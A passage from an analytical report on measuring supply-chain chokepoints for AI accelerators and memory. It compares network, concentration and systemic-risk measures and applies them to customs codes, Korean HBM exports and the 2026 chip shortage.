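The age of the American table probably matters less for the equipment result. Chip factories in the United States were not yet using EUV for volume production in 2017, so the table may misstate their need for materials such as photoresists and masks. But a newer table would still count the scanners as investment. Inomata and colleagues expect the next detailed American table, for 2022, to appear in 2027.

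The equal split is a weak explanation for Taiwan's share, because it divides exposure among firms in one country and can't move direct exposure from the Netherlands to Taiwan. On longer paths it could do so by giving too much weight to the wrong intermediary. It causes much larger errors when the aim is to find a particular firm. *Italian Business-to-Business Invoicing Data* (2026) finds that 3 per cent of the links between Italian firms carry more than 80 per cent of the value traded. That figure covers the whole economy, and sales to one buyer may vary less among its suppliers of a single product, but they are unlikely to be equal.

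Better estimates of the weights may be hard to get from FactSet alone. *Reconstructing firm-level input-output networks from partial information* (2023) used another method to estimate them from FactSet data. No customer in those estimates accounted for more than about 0.7 per cent of a supplier's sales, even though FactSet tends to record customers that account for at least 10 per cent. The same method gave a maximum of 78 per cent for firms in Ecuador. The FactSet estimates therefore missed the strongest dependencies, which are the ones needed to find chokepoints.

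### Screening and the planned repairs

Inomata and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They call the TSMC and SMIC exercise a "screening step" for finding "candidate structures" and consider it poorly suited to measuring absolute size or establishing causes. They recommend then splitting the scores by number of links, checking the important firms by name, and repeating the calculation with different weights.

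This is a fair defence of the Nexperia result, since the method pointed to a supplier that Volkswagen could then investigate. It is less convincing for chip-making equipment. False alarms are acceptable in a screening step because the follow-up will remove them, but a supplier with a score near zero never reaches the follow-up. A search that includes chip factories would be safer if it listed the suppliers of essential machines separately and examined all of them, whatever their scores.

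One of the four improvements the researchers plan is to use trade statistics with six-digit HS codes, which would give more accurate country shares. The Dutch share should rise, because customs offices record an imported scanner whether or not accountants class it as investment. But a link's weight is a product of several numbers, so it will still be zero if the input coefficient is zero, however accurate the country share is. The researchers would therefore have to use the trade statistics to change both the country share and the input coefficient.

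Inomata and colleagues also plan to use generative AI to remove implausible combinations of activities, which should reduce duplicate paths like Volkswagen's. They intend to account for substitutability too, drawing on earlier research about how quickly buyers can replace a product or its supplier. This may be the most valuable change for finding chokepoints, because cheap but irreplaceable parts could then score highly.

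Finally, they want to simulate events such as an export ban on a material or the addition of a supplier to the Entity List. They favour agent-based models, in which each firm follows simple rules, because a full model of the economy would need too much computing for so many links. They would improve the data first, which is the right order because a simulated halt in ASML's deliveries would have no effect on TSMC if the link between them still had a weight of zero.

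## Choosing a measure of importance

The exposure score adds up cost shares along supply paths, so it can miss a machine that accountants class as investment. Analysts can also score a node in a trade network by counting its customers, the paths through it or the firms that supply it, or by simulating its loss. These scores often conflict. An invented supply chain is small enough that analysts can check each score by hand.

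### Nine products and ten arrows

In this example, steel goes into lithography scanners, server racks and cooling equipment, and optics go into scanners. Chip factories use the scanners to make processor dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits. Dies and memory go into accelerators, and accelerators, racks and cooling equipment go into servers. If every input is necessary and nobody has stocks or old machines to fall back on, losing any of the eight inputs stops all server production.

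The simplest measure is an input's *number of outgoing links*, the number of products that use it directly. Steel has three, servers have none and everything else has one. The count gives a first idea of how many industries a shortage would affect.

The *hub score* also takes account of which products use the input. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg devised it in the 1990s for ranking web pages. Each product has a hub score *h* and a second score, *a*, called its authority:

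*hᵢ* = sum of *aⱼ* over the products *j* that use *i*, and *aⱼ* = sum of *hᵢ* over the inputs *i* of *j*.

A computer starts with equal scores and repeats the two sums, rescaling each time, until the scores settle. An input gets a high hub score if it goes into products that have many other widely used inputs, so the inputs with high hub scores are those that complicated products tend to share.

*Betweenness* counts the shortest paths that run through a product. If *g*(*s*, *t*) is the number of shortest paths from *s* to *t*, and *g*(*s*, *t* | *v*) is the number of those that pass through *v*, then

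*B*(*v*) = Σ *g*(*s*, *t* | *v*) / *g*(*s*, *t*),

where the sum runs over all pairs of other products that a path connects. It shows which products lie between many others.

| Product | Outgoing links | Hub score (highest = 1) | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Optics | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Scanner | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Die | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Memory | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Accelerator | 1 | 0 | 4 |
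| Rack | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cooling | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Server | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the three columns shows that all eight inputs are equally necessary. Steel ranks first on links and hub score. Optics have a hub score only because they share a customer with steel, and memory has none.

Betweenness is zero for optics and memory because they have no recorded inputs, so no path can pass through them. The same is true of any product at the start of a recorded chain, however important it is. If someone added glass as an input to optics, the betweenness of optics would jump from 0 to 4, although servers would not need optics any more than before. O'Clery and colleagues' default test finds no inputs for a product with a single maker, so a network built with that test gives a perfect monopoly the lowest possible betweenness. If the scanner lost its two incoming arrows for this reason, its score would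 fall from 5 to 0.

Shortest paths also suit production badly. The shortest route from steel to a server goes through racks or cooling equipment, so the longer route through the scanner isn't counted, even though the server needs both. A message or payment can often take another route, but extra steel can't make up for a server's missing memory. According to *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner, 2026), researchers first used betweenness as a simple risk measure for financial networks, then improved on it with measures that follow losses from bank to bank.

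### Counting the sellers

The scores so far leave out how many firms sell each product. The HHI, the sum of squared market shares, accounts for this. Suppose 50 mills of equal size make the steel, three equal firms make the memory and one firm makes the optics. The HHIs are 200, 3,333 and 10,000. If one supplier fails and nobody else can produce more, the loss is 2 per cent of the steel, a third of the memory or all of the optics. The HHI therefore correctly ranks optics above steel, which none of the network scores did. On its own it would be just as misleading, since a decorative badge for the front of the server would also score 10,000 if only one firm made it.

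Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. The last column below shows this number for Akimitsu's figures, which date from July 2026.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
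| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |

Some of these figures are minimums because Akimitsu squares only the shares of the firms that a source names. This hardly matters for packaging, where the score would be only 8,200 even if a single firm had the remaining 10 per cent. Akimitsu gives no HHI for AI accelerators, but one firm's 86 per cent share puts it at 7,396 or more. The cloud figure is less certain for compute governance because it uses revenue shares as a stand-in for computing capacity, and a company that earns a lot from storing files may own fewer accelerators than its revenue suggests.

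The result also depends heavily on how one defines the market. Five firms have 70 per cent of the market for chip-making equipment. If they were equal in size, they would contribute 980 to the HHI. EUV scanners are part of that market, but treated as a separate market they have an HHI of 10,000, because only one firm sells them.

Economists' more basic objection is that concentration is not the same as market power. Akimitsu cites Carl Shapiro, who argues that a market can become concentrated because efficient firms win customers. Akimitsu also cites Steven Berry and two co-authors, who warn against inferring market power from concentration without studying the industry. A firm with a 90 per cent share may be unable to raise its price if rivals can enter easily or its customers can bargain hard.

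Akimitsu replies that the objection applies mainly to markets that are defined too broadly. Advanced packaging and EUV lithography are single steps for which a chip-maker has no substitute, so a high HHI for them reflects a real bottleneck. This seems right for EUV, but as a general defence it is a little circular because it assumes that users have no substitute, which the HHI can't show.

Akimitsu's own evidence on gallium also shows how power can fade. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina and recover almost none of the gallium in it. One assessment that Akimitsu cites puts potential gallium supply from existing bauxite and zinc processing at five times current production. China's power over gallium, which has an HHI of 9,804, therefore lasts about as long as it takes others to install recovery equipment.

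### Why spending misleads

One could rank products by how much buyers spend on them, instead of counting paths or sellers. Hulten's theorem, from 1978, gives this measure a theoretical basis. It holds that in an efficient economy, a small change in one producer's productivity affects total output in proportion to that producer's sales as a share of GDP, whatever the structure of the network. If sales are 4 per cent of GDP, a 1 per cent fall in productivity reduces total output by about 0.04 per cent.

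Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, show that the theorem is only a first approximation, accurate for small changes but a poor guide to large disruptions. Walmart and electricity production each have sales of about 4 per cent of US GDP, so the theorem gives them the same importance, even though losing much of the electricity supply would do more harm than a similar loss at Walmart. As an input becomes scarce, its price and its share of spending can rise sharply, and each further loss does more damage than the one before. When Baqaee and Farhi allowed for this in the oil shocks of the 1970s, their estimate of the damage rose from 0.23 to 0.61 per cent of world output.

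The same point applies to a chip factory. Suppose an input accounts for a share θ of the factory's costs and its supply falls by half. Models of production networks most often assume a *Cobb-Douglas* recipe, in which other inputs can smoothly take its place. Output is then proportional to the amount of the input raised to the power θ. If θ is 0.1 per cent, output falls to 0.5^0.001 = 0.9993 of its old level, a loss of 0.07 per cent. With a fixed recipe, which economists call a *Leontief* technology, output falls by 50 per cent whatever the input's cost share. In this example, that loss is about 700 times as large as under Cobb-Douglas.

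Most real inputs are somewhere in between. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another by an elasticity of substitution σ, which is 0 for a fixed recipe and 1 for Cobb-Douglas. If the amount of the input falls to a fraction *x*, the fraction of output that remains is

*y* = [θ*x*^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − θ]^(σ/(σ−1)).

| Elasticity σ | Output lost when half of an input with a 0.1% cost share disappears |
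|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 4.5% |
| 0.05 | 28% |
| 0 (fixed recipe) | 50% |

Bormans, Renneberg and Reynaerts (2025) use the same kind of formula in *Simulating Supply Shocks in Global Production*. They stress that even a little substitutability softens a shock a great deal, so standardising parts may protect an economy as much as finding more suppliers would. But this sensitivity makes it harder to identify chokepoints. In the table, the estimated loss rises from under half a per cent to over 25 per cent as σ falls from 0.2 to 0.05. Probably no one could measure σ for a photoresist that precisely, so it is probably better to ask an engineer whether the factory can run without the input.

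Baqaee and Farhi distinguish between products from different industries, which tend to complement one another, and firms in the same industry, which tend to be substitutes. Sales therefore understate the harm from losing all steel and overstate the harm from losing one steel mill, because other mills could replace much of its output. ASML is unusual because it is the only maker of EUV machines, so losing the firm would also mean losing the product.

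### Simulating the loss of a firm

Diem, Borsos and colleagues proposed the *economic systemic risk index* (ESRI) in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (2021). It estimates how much of an economy's output would disappear if a particular firm failed and nobody replaced its supply and demand. The calculation combines recipes, sellers and network links in four steps.

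1. Remove the firm from the network.
2. Pass the shortage on to its customers, then to their customers. A manufacturer that has half of an essential input makes at most half as much, while a missing non-essential input reduces output more gently. The shortage is smaller if the failed firm had a small share of its industry, because the model assumes that such firms are easier to replace.
3. Pass the lost orders back to the firm's suppliers, then to their suppliers.
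4. When the losses stop spreading, take the larger of the two losses for each firm and average them, weighted by sales.

In symbols,

ESRIᵢ = Σ (*sⱼ* / *S*)(1 − *hⱼ*),

where *sⱼ* is firm *j*'s sales, *S* is the sales of all firms and *hⱼ* is the fraction of *j*'s output that remains.

Diem and colleagues used 2017 tax records to calculate the index for 91,595 Hungarian firms. Thirty-two firms scored about 0.23, meaning that the failure of any one would affect about 23 per cent of output, while 99.8 per cent of firms scored below 1 per cent. Some of the 32 were small, and about a third were on the edge of the group and scored highly because they supplied its core. The researchers point out that such a firm becomes less risky if its customer finds a second supplier.

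These results are plausible, and a ranking by size would not have shown them. They also depend on which inputs the researchers treat as essential. The group at the top disappeared when they treated every input as non-essential, and 66 firms scored about 0.42 when they treated every input as essential. The main version assumes that a manufacturer can't do without any input from another producer of physical goods, but can partly do without services. This is a sensible first guess for a whole economy, but it makes office furniture as essential to a chip factory as photoresist.

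The rule would also get scanners wrong, in the opposite direction from the exposure score. A tax record doesn't show whether a payment was for a machine or a material, so the model would probably show the chip factory stopping as soon as the scanner maker failed, even though the scanners already installed would keep working.

Diem and colleagues had no data on imports, exports or foreign networks. A chip study with the same gaps would miss most of the supply chain. The top of their ranking was also not very stable, since only 20 of the 32 riskiest firms in 2016 were still in the top group a year later.

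Researchers have since found small high-risk cores in several other countries, and the index has informed government work on supply-chain resilience, according to *ESRIcascade.jl* (2026), which presents faster software for calculating it. But the estimated losses vary widely. Fessina, Cimini and colleagues (2024) used Ecuadorian data from 2008 in *Inferring firm-level supply chain networks with realistic systemic risk* and found that the failure of any of the ten riskiest firms would cut output by 40 to 50 per cent. Fialkowski and colleagues used data from 2015 and found 64 firms that would each cut output by more than 80 per cent if it failed. Ecuador is unlikely to have changed that much in seven years. The earlier network left out smaller transactions, which may explain part of the gap. The ranking of firms is probably more reliable than the percentages.

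The weights in the formula also need to change for compute governance. A firm that stops a tenth of a country's food production would get a higher ESRI than one that stops all its accelerator production. An analyst can instead average the losses over makers of accelerators or servers alone. In the invented network, with recipes fixed and no replacement suppliers, a steel mill would then score 2 per cent, a memory firm 33 and the optics firm 100.

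Adding up scores for single firms can still greatly understate the damage when firms fail together. Fialkowski and colleagues simulated such failures in the network around Ecuador's shellfish trade. Losing the largest cargo handler cut output by 6.5 per cent, and losing the fifth largest cut it by 0.2 per cent, but losing both cut it by 35 per cent. Either one could be partly replaced as long as the other still worked. For the most extreme pair of firms in the national network, the separate losses added up to 0.36 per cent of output, while the joint loss was 94 per cent.

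Such pairs are rare. In a random sample of two million pairs, only 0.14 per cent did more than four times as much damage together as separately. But the paired firms had nothing in particular in common. An earthquake or an export ban in South Korea could stop two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory at once, so an analyst should simulate their loss together.

### What disasters reveal about substitutes

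All these simulations need information about which inputs are hard to replace. Natural disasters provide some, because they interrupt supply for reasons unrelated to the customer. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, studied 30 years of major disasters in the United States. They identified suppliers and their customers from listed companies' disclosures of their main customers. They then compared sales growth between firms with a supplier headquartered in a county hit by a disaster and other firms.

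Barrot and Sauvagnat find that a customer's sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points after a disaster hit one of its suppliers. The suppliers in their sample provided only a small share of their customers' inputs, so this is direct evidence against using cost shares to judge importance. They estimate that each dollar of sales lost by suppliers led to $2.40 of lost sales among customers. Sales did not rebound later, which suggests that they were lost rather than postponed.

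The harm came almost entirely from suppliers of *specific* inputs, meaning inputs that a buyer cannot easily get elsewhere. Barrot and Sauvagnat used three measures of specificity: the supplier's research spending, its number of patents, and a standard classification that separates goods with a quoted market price from those that differ by seller. The customer's other suppliers also lost sales, but only when the disrupted supplier made a specific input.

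These indicators are attractive because an analyst could look up the patents and research budget of every listed toolmaker in an afternoon, without access to secret trade records. ASML would surely score highly, but gallium producers might not, because gallium is a bulk metal that takes little research to make. Gallium buyers are in a difficult position because they have only one country to buy from, which the HHI captures but patents don't. Most of the disasters used for the estimates were also brief and local, so the estimates don't show what would happen if an input disappeared for years.

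The 2011 Japanese earthquake was a larger test. As Akimitsu recounts, Vasco Carvalho and colleagues (2021) traced its effects through supplier links and found that they spread upstream and downstream, adding up to a sizeable loss for the whole economy. This supports the decision to simulate lost orders as well as lost supplies. A chip-maker that lacks one gas also stops buying its other materials, and the suppliers of those materials may then cut production.

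### Lists of critical inputs

Governments usually can't wait for a disaster, so some researchers start with a list of critical products and estimate what losing them would cost. *Inputs in distress*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Panon, Lebastard and colleagues, uses 2019 customs data and company accounts from Belgium, France, Italy, Slovenia and Spain. Its list has 667 six-digit products, including integrated circuits and insulin. Each is an advanced technology, an input to the green transition or a product for which the European Commission had found that the European Union depends on foreign supplies.

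These products make up just 1.1 per cent of purchases for the median manufacturer that imports any of them. Panon and colleagues simulated a 50 per cent cut in supplies from China and countries politically close to it. With no substitution between critical and other inputs, manufacturing would lose between 2.0 per cent of its value added in Belgium and 3.1 per cent in Italy and Slovenia. As they raised the elasticity of substitution from 0 to 0.2, the losses shrank towards zero.

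Even the model's harshest case is milder than a fixed recipe, because it lets labour and capital partly make up for missing inputs. If a firm spends 60 per cent of its turnover on inputs and loses half of its critical ones, it loses 30 per cent of its value added, whereas a strictly fixed recipe would halve its output. The model also covers only firms' own imports, so it leaves out Chinese materials that a factory buys through a domestic supplier.

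The larger difficulty for finding chokepoints is that each simulation gives every critical input the same elasticity. The results therefore show which firms, regions and industries depend most on the list, but not which of the 667 products would be hardest to replace. The researchers had some direct evidence on this from an ECB survey of 66 large firms. About 40 per cent of the firms relied on critical inputs from China, and almost 90 per cent of the manufacturers among them thought these would be hard or very hard to get elsewhere. A similar survey with questions about particular products and the months needed to replace them would be more useful than a better estimate of σ.

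Trade data can at least help show whether a country relies on one supplier by choice or because it has few alternatives. Bormans and colleagues calculate two HHIs for each product, one for the buying country's own sources and one for all the world's exporters. If the first is high and the second low, the buyer has chosen to rely on one country and could probably switch in time. If both are high, there may be no other country to buy from. They class a product as a vulnerability only if both HHIs pass a threshold and the buying country imports more of the product than it exports. Common thresholds are equivalent to 2,500 to 5,000 on the 10,000-point scale.

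*Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* (April 2025), from the University of Virginia's National Security Data and Policy Institute, addresses the same problem for the materials used to make chips. It mapped 18 essential materials and found that many pass through several exporting countries, so the last exporter may not be the country that controls supply. It also found that many of the materials are by-products of producing others, such as zinc or bauxite, so their supply depends on markets unrelated to chips.

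In July, a second paper with the same main title looked for exporters that would be hard to replace. NSDPI warns that trade data record past choices and may not show whether those choices reflect preference or constraint. Its researchers combined network analysis with machine learning to find countries that strongly affect the flow of materials and have unusual export patterns. They then assessed possible substitutes for the top-ranked countries by hand. The method identified the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Turkey, the United States and Japan.

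It also gave too little weight to China, as NSDPI acknowledges. This is a serious flaw in a study of chip materials, given China's share of gallium alone. Perhaps an algorithm that searches for unusual patterns doesn't flag a country that exports almost everything. But an exporter with an ordinary pattern may also be hard to replace if it is the only large producer. A simple HHI for each material would have shown this concentration, and is worth calculating alongside any more elaborate method.

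### A rule for choosing

Someone looking for chokepoints in AI hardware should start from the accelerator and work upstream, rather than start from the top of an economy-wide ranking.

1. **List everything an accelerator needs**, including the machines that make it, whatever the links cost. A product with a betweenness of zero stays on the list.
2. **Remove what makers could do without or replace in time.** Engineers and purchasing managers are the best source. Patents and research spending can help decide which inputs to ask about first.
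3. **Count the sellers of what is left.** Use firms' or plants' shares for disruption and countries' shares for denial, with allied countries merged if they would act together. For monitoring, skip this step and find out who keeps records of the buyers.
4. **Simulate the loss of the remaining candidates**, removing together any firms that one event or one government could stop together. Run the simulation with a fixed recipe and again with some substitution. If a candidate matters only in one of the two, go back to the engineers.

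After these steps, outgoing links can help separate inputs that pass every test for denial. Unlike in a usual ranking, the input with fewer links to other industries is the better choice, because withholding it would harm fewer bystanders.

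## Applying the method to AI chips and memory

To trace the supply chain upstream from an accelerator, an analyst first has to find the accelerator in the trade records. This is hard because its HS code depends on the form in which it ships. A package shipped on its own is most likely classified as a processor, since that category includes processors combined with memory. An accelerator on a board is usually classified as a computer part, and when one ships inside a server, the server is classified as a "processing unit".

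| Good | Six-digit code | What else has this code |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator package | 8542.31 | Processors and controllers for phones, cars and washing machines |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 8542.32 | All other memory chips |
| Accelerator on a board | 8473.30 | Gaming graphics cards and other computer parts |
| Tray or rack of accelerators | 8471.50 | Ordinary servers and gaming PCs |

The first six digits are the same in every country that uses the system. Countries can add more digits, so the next step is to check whether any have added a line for AI hardware.

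### Racks and gaming PCs

The ten-digit tariff codes used by the United States don't help much in separating AI servers from other computers. In March 2026, U.S. Customs and Border Protection put the GB300 NVL72, an NVIDIA rack with 72 GPUs, under 8471.50.0150 (*The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement*, 2026). In April, it gave the same code to five gaming PCs (*The tariff classification, country of origin, and eligibility*, 2026) and a Dell database server (*The tariff classification of a data processing server from Poland*, 2026). A rack costs millions of dollars and a gaming PC a few thousand, so an analyst can separate them by value per unit if the records include both the number of units and the declared value.

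Boards are no easier to isolate by trade code. *GPU Market December 2024* (2024) places most GPUs under the American code 8473.30.1180, but its trade figures cover everything in 8473.30, because not all countries report ten-digit codes. Even the ten-digit code would miss some GPUs, since U.S. Customs and Border Protection classified an external box containing a gaming GPU under 8473.30.5100.

The American government faced the same problem when it imposed a 25 per cent tariff on a few AI chips in January 2026. The proclamation, which appears as the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), lists three six-digit codes and then adds technical limits. One limit is on total processing performance (TPP):

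TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bit length of the operation).

A chip that does 300 trillion such operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800. The tariff covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 whose memory delivers between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. A second, even narrower band covers a faster chip. The government's fact sheet listed the intended chips as NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*.

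The proclamation also created new tariff headings that depend on use. For example, a covered chip goes under one heading if it is for a large American data centre and under another if it is for research. A chip that the importer means to resell abroad would ordinarily go under the heading that carries the tariff, with no refund when it leaves. An entry under these headings shows both the kind of accelerator and its declared purpose, far more than an ordinary customs code does. But both bands have upper limits, and newer chips such as those in the GB300 exceed them, so the best racks go into a residual heading that also includes gaming PCs.

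### Korea's code for multichip memory

Most countries' codes for memory are equally broad. Wove's tariff guide *Over 1 gigabit* gives one American code for all DRAM (the standard working memory of computers) above 1 gigabit, which would put HBM under the same code as laptop memory. Japan does have a separate code for memory chips without a casing, though, according to the Japan Tariff Association's *HS Code8542.32*. For servers, an older list from BSMI, Taiwan's standards bureau, has a single national code for all of 8471.50, but Taiwan may have divided it since.

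South Korea has the most useful code, 8542.32.3000, which separates "multichip integrated circuits" from other memory (Treayo, *What is the Korea import tariff for HS 85423230*). An HBM stack contains several chips, and in September 2025 the Taiwanese trade newspaper Digitimes linked Korea's rising multichip exports to growing HBM sales to Taiwan. The code still isn't specific to HBM, because phones also use multichip memory packages.

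Prices give a rough idea of how much other memory such figures can contain. TrendForce's *HBM3E Spot Prices Said to Be 4–5× LTA Levels* (2026) reports Korean trade association data on exports of DRAM for AI chips, a group that includes HBM and low-power memory. The average price in July was $22.90 a unit. A stack of HBM3E, the generation before the newest, reportedly cost $2,100 on the open market, four to five times its long-term contract price, which puts the contract price between $420 and $525. Even if every other unit had been worth nothing, HBM at $420 a stack could have made up at most one unit in 18.

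Between May and July the number of units fell by 13.2 per cent, while their total value rose by 18.5 per cent. Nearly all the units were something other than HBM, so Korea's shipments of HBM stacks could have grown throughout the period even though the total number of units fell.

The codes also affect the product network. In O'Clery and colleagues' four-digit version, the arrow from memory to accelerator starts and ends at the same node because the two products share a code. Six-digit codes would restore that arrow but not the one from tray to rack, because both are 8471.50.

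Export controls use yet another set of definitions. The American control on HBM applies to memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, according to The Asia Business Daily. No customs code records that property, so even if Korean records show multichip memory going to China, they don't show whether the shipment needed a licence.

### From South Korea to Texas

The GB300 ruling shows how one kind of rack moves across borders. A customs agent requested the ruling for Pegatron Technology Texas, part of a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. Compute trays made in Taiwan, each with four GPUs, go to Mexico, where workers install 18 trays in a rack and add cooling, power and network equipment. The finished rack then goes to the United States. The table extends this route back to the memory, under the assumption that one server maker handles everything from tray to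 rack.

| Movement | Customs record | Firms on the record |
|---|---|---|
| HBM from South Korea to a packaging plant in Taiwan | 8542.32 | A memory maker and probably TSMC |
| Accelerator to the tray maker, within Taiwan | None | None |
| Tray from Taiwan to Mexico | 8471.50 | Two branches of the server maker |
| Rack from Mexico to Texas | 8471.50 | Two branches of the server maker |
| Rack to a data centre, within the United States | None | None |

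NVIDIA may not appear in any of these records, even as a buyer of memory if the stacks ship directly to TSMC. Yet TrendForce reports that NVIDIA's long-term purchase commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter of 2026, and that the latest commitments are mainly for memory. In a firm network built from such records, the server maker would be at the centre instead of NVIDIA, and the cloud company that ends up with the rack would also be missing.

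When a company ships goods between its own branches, it sets the price itself, so the declared value may differ from what an outside buyer would pay. O'Clery and colleagues merge branches only within a country, so the Mexican branch counts as a separate firm. Because it buys and sells processing units, it looks like a reseller, even though it does the final assembly.

The same GPUs also appear twice in the trade statistics. Taiwan exported $2.7 billion of goods, mainly graphics cards, to Mexico in January 2025, according to TrendForce's *Taiwan's Exports to Mexico Soar 480% in January, Fueled by GPU Demand* (2025). S&P Global (2026) reports that 93.9 per cent of Mexico's server exports went to the United States. Adding the two countries' exports together would count many chips once as parts and again inside assembled racks.

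The rack has two legal origins. U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruled that it comes from Taiwan for the purpose of extra tariffs, because the trays do the computing, and assembly in Mexico doesn't turn them into something new. But the rack counts as a North American product under the North American trade agreement, because the agreement lists "digital processing units" among the goods that qualify wherever their parts come from.

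Counting servers by where their trays were made, rather than where they were assembled, can greatly change a measure of concentration. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* cites a bank's estimate that Taiwan supplied 36 per cent of American server imports in the first half of 2026 and Mexico 34.5 per cent. Counted separately, the two countries add about 2,490 to the HHI. If all the Mexican servers were built around Taiwanese trays and were counted as Taiwanese, the figure would be about 4,970. The higher figure better reflects the risk of disruption, since an earthquake in Taiwan would stop the Mexican factories once they ran out of trays.

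Recorded destinations can also mislead. When the United States restricted HBM exports in December 2024, The Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM from China* reported that SK hynix exported most of its HBM to the United States. Korean trade data, however, showed memory exports to Taiwan rising by 225.7 per cent in the first half of 2024, to $4.26 billion. Evertiq's *Korea's memory exports to Taiwan spike 225% driven by strong HBM demand* explains that SK hynix was supplying NVIDIA, whose accelerators TSMC packages. Both accounts can be right if the first classifies exports by the customer's nationality and the second by shipping destination. By 2025 Taiwan was taking 19.9 per cent of Korea's chip exports, up from 9.0 per cent in 2022, according to Bank of Korea figures in Financial News' *AI Reshapes the Semiconductor Export Map* (2026). That rise reflects where chips are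 packaged, so it is weak evidence of who uses the compute.

### The shortage of 2026

Both processors and memory ran short in 2026, so that year is a good test of what trade data can detect. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes the shortage to cautious investment by a few manufacturers. TSMC, which makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, and the main memory makers all invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. New factories take years to build, so the manufacturers could not catch up when demand from AI companies grew faster than they had expected.

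There is no single figure for the shortfall. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive said demand was about three times what the company could produce. That may overstate real demand, because customers who fear a shortage may order more than they need, as CNAS says many did after the pandemic. Even so, TSMC's most advanced lines in volume use ran at around 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025 and near or above 100 per cent from late that year, partly because the company delayed maintenance. Analysts also cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because Google couldn't get enough advanced packaging.

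Memory may stay scarce for longer. The three makers of HBM also dominate the market for ordinary DRAM. A gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so each factory line that switches to HBM takes a lot of memory away from phones and PCs. Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600 per cent in 2025. TSMC expects supply to catch up with demand in 2027 at the earliest, while the head of SK hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030. TrendForce reports that Samsung has committed about 70 per cent of its memory capacity through 2031 to long-term contracts, so a new buyer may find little left at any price.

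### Whether trade data gave early warning

Trade data did show signs of strain before TSMC's chief executive spoke. Around the third quarter of 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Chipbook Sample* (2025), a set of industry charts based largely on trade statistics, showed rising HBM exports from Korea and shrinking DRAM stocks in Taiwan. The stocks were probably the better signal. SemiAnalysis' *Chipbook May '26 Edition* (2026) reports that by March 2026 they had fallen for 12 months in a row, to 61 per cent below their level a year earlier. But a network of cross-border sales would not include them, because they are inventory.

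Rising exports alone are weak evidence of a shortage, because exports also rise when supply is growing fast enough to meet demand. A stronger sign is a jump in value without a similar jump in quantity. SemiAnalysis found this in April 2026, when Korea's memory exports were up 262 per cent by value on a year earlier, but the combined weight of memory exports from Korea, China and Taiwan was roughly flat. Manufacturers had already been talking about the shortage for months.

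Customs records are unlikely to reveal such news regularly before manufacturers know it. Customers order chips long before anyone ships them, so the seller learns about rising demand first. An outside analyst who can't see order books could still learn something from trade data if they arrive quickly. Korea's simple monthly totals for July 2026 came out on August 31, which made them more useful for this purpose than GSCIP's billion transactions between named firms. GSCIP's data stop in 2023, so they would have been no use here.

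The processor shortage was also harder to detect than the memory shortage, because trade records cover only cross-border sales and don't show how much spare capacity TSMC has at its factories in Taiwan.

Some analysts look at inputs instead. In March 2026 Goldman Sachs used data on Japanese chemical exports to Icheon, the site of an SK hynix plant, to estimate HBM shipments that the companies don't disclose, according to StockHub's *AI-Driven Export Surprise and the Return of K-Semiconductors* (2026). This is an example of backward linkage. Its accuracy depends on how closely use of the chemical tracks HBM production, and the estimate would mix HBM with ordinary DRAM if the plant used the same chemical for both.

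### Memory made in China

HBM matters particularly for China because the American export control cut off its foreign supply. About 20 per cent of Samsung's HBM exports went to China before the control took effect. In its *2026 Global HBM Market Forecast*, TrendForce expects restrictions on manufacturing equipment to hold back Chinese suppliers while the three established makers expand.

Export records can't be used to measure Chinese HBM output, because stacks made in China for Chinese accelerators are never exported. They do show a sharp rise in exports of other memory. SemiAnalysis tracks shipments from the areas where three companies have factories: CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker; YMTC, which mainly makes flash storage; and SK hynix, a Korean company with a plant in Wuxi. The last column below is growth in value divided by growth in units.

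| Factory areas | Value, April 2026 against April 2025 | Units | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT | +776% | +39% | 6.3 times as high |
| YMTC | +651% | +10% | 6.8 times as high |
| SK hynix, Wuxi | +303% | −4% | 4.2 times as high |

The sixfold rise in CXMT's average price is poor evidence of Chinese progress in HBM, though it doesn't rule out such progress. CXMT may have started to export something much more advanced, but the general rise in memory prices is a simpler explanation. YMTC's average price rose even more, and YMTC makes flash storage, not HBM.

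Some of the Chinese memory exports in the table also belong to SK hynix, so "Chinese memory exports" should not be mapped as exports by Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis infers the company from the location, so SK hynix's total would include exports by any other company in the same area.

### Unusual flows and their explanations

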